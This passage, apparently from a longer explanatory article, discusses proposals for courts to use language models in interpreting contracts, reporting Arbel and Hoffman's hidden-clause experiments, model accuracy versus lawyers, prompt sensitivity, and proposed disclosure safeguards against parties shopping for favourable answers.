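If a dispute reaches court, a language model may help interpret the contract. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court described having a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means in an insurance case. Colorado Lawyer (2026) recounts that he found the dictionary definitions unsatisfying and thought models might capture ordinary usage better, though the court's decision didn't depend on the answer.

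The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed in the same year that courts use models to interpret contracts. Critics objected that nobody could check the results, because there is no answer key for what a contract means. Arbel and Hoffman responded in *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026) with the hidden-clause tests described earlier, which use the parties' own wording as the answer key.

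The main experiment used three contracts and a multiple-choice question about a dispute under each. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. Members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six leading models 88%. On a stricter test that added a question about the clause's details, people scored about 26% and the models 54%.

One of the contracts was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, which predicted that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. Many of the lawyers who got this wrong assumed that only a signed purchase order could make the company pay, which is a common arrangement. But the hidden clause required it to pay for stock produced on the basis of its forecasts. The models also made mistakes on this contract. In 84 runs they answered the first question correctly, but they never then picked the right price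 for the bottles. Most chose the price that appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

The models relied partly on what contracts usually say. When the researchers withheld the contract and gave only its title, accuracy was still 68%. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite party, it was 60%, which suggests that the models adjusted to the new text but clung to their original expectations. On the 119 contracts mentioned earlier, they recovered 93.6% of clauses that followed the usual legal or market rule and 59.8% of those that departed from it. (A model sorted the clauses into the two groups, so these figures are only suggestive.)

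A further test on 145 newly filed agreements used yes-or-no questions. On disputes that other models found difficult, access to the contract raised the models' accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance. The researchers selected these disputes for their difficulty, so the result doesn't represent ordinary questions, though parties are more likely to take the difficult ones to court.

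Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's answer. *Generative Gap Filling* reanalyses a sceptical study by Jonathan Choi that reworded five legal questions 2,000 times each. GPT-4.1's answer changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of the questions, but in somewhere between 28% and 52% for another. Arbel and Hoffman reply that human readers also disagree, often by more. That is a fair point about accuracy, but a party can ask a model the same question 500 times and submit only the answer that best suits its case, which it can't do with a human judge.

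To limit this, the paper proposes that each side disclose its model, version and prompt, and that the judge weigh the output as evidence and explain the decision. Parties could also name a model in the contract, as they do when choosing which state's law applies. That would stop them from shopping for a favourable model once a dispute arises, although the chosen model might no longer be available by then.

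The experiment also differs from a real dispute because the parties had agreed on every hidden clause, while real contracts are often silent because the parties disagreed or never considered the point. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method reveals little about cases where the parties disagreed. The method would probably not help the small firm either, because a cap on "total liability" leaves no obvious gap to fill. Even if a court found one, the model would tend to supply the usual term, and the firm wanted something more generous than the usual cap. Signers who want unusual terms therefore have the most to lose if they leave them out of the document.
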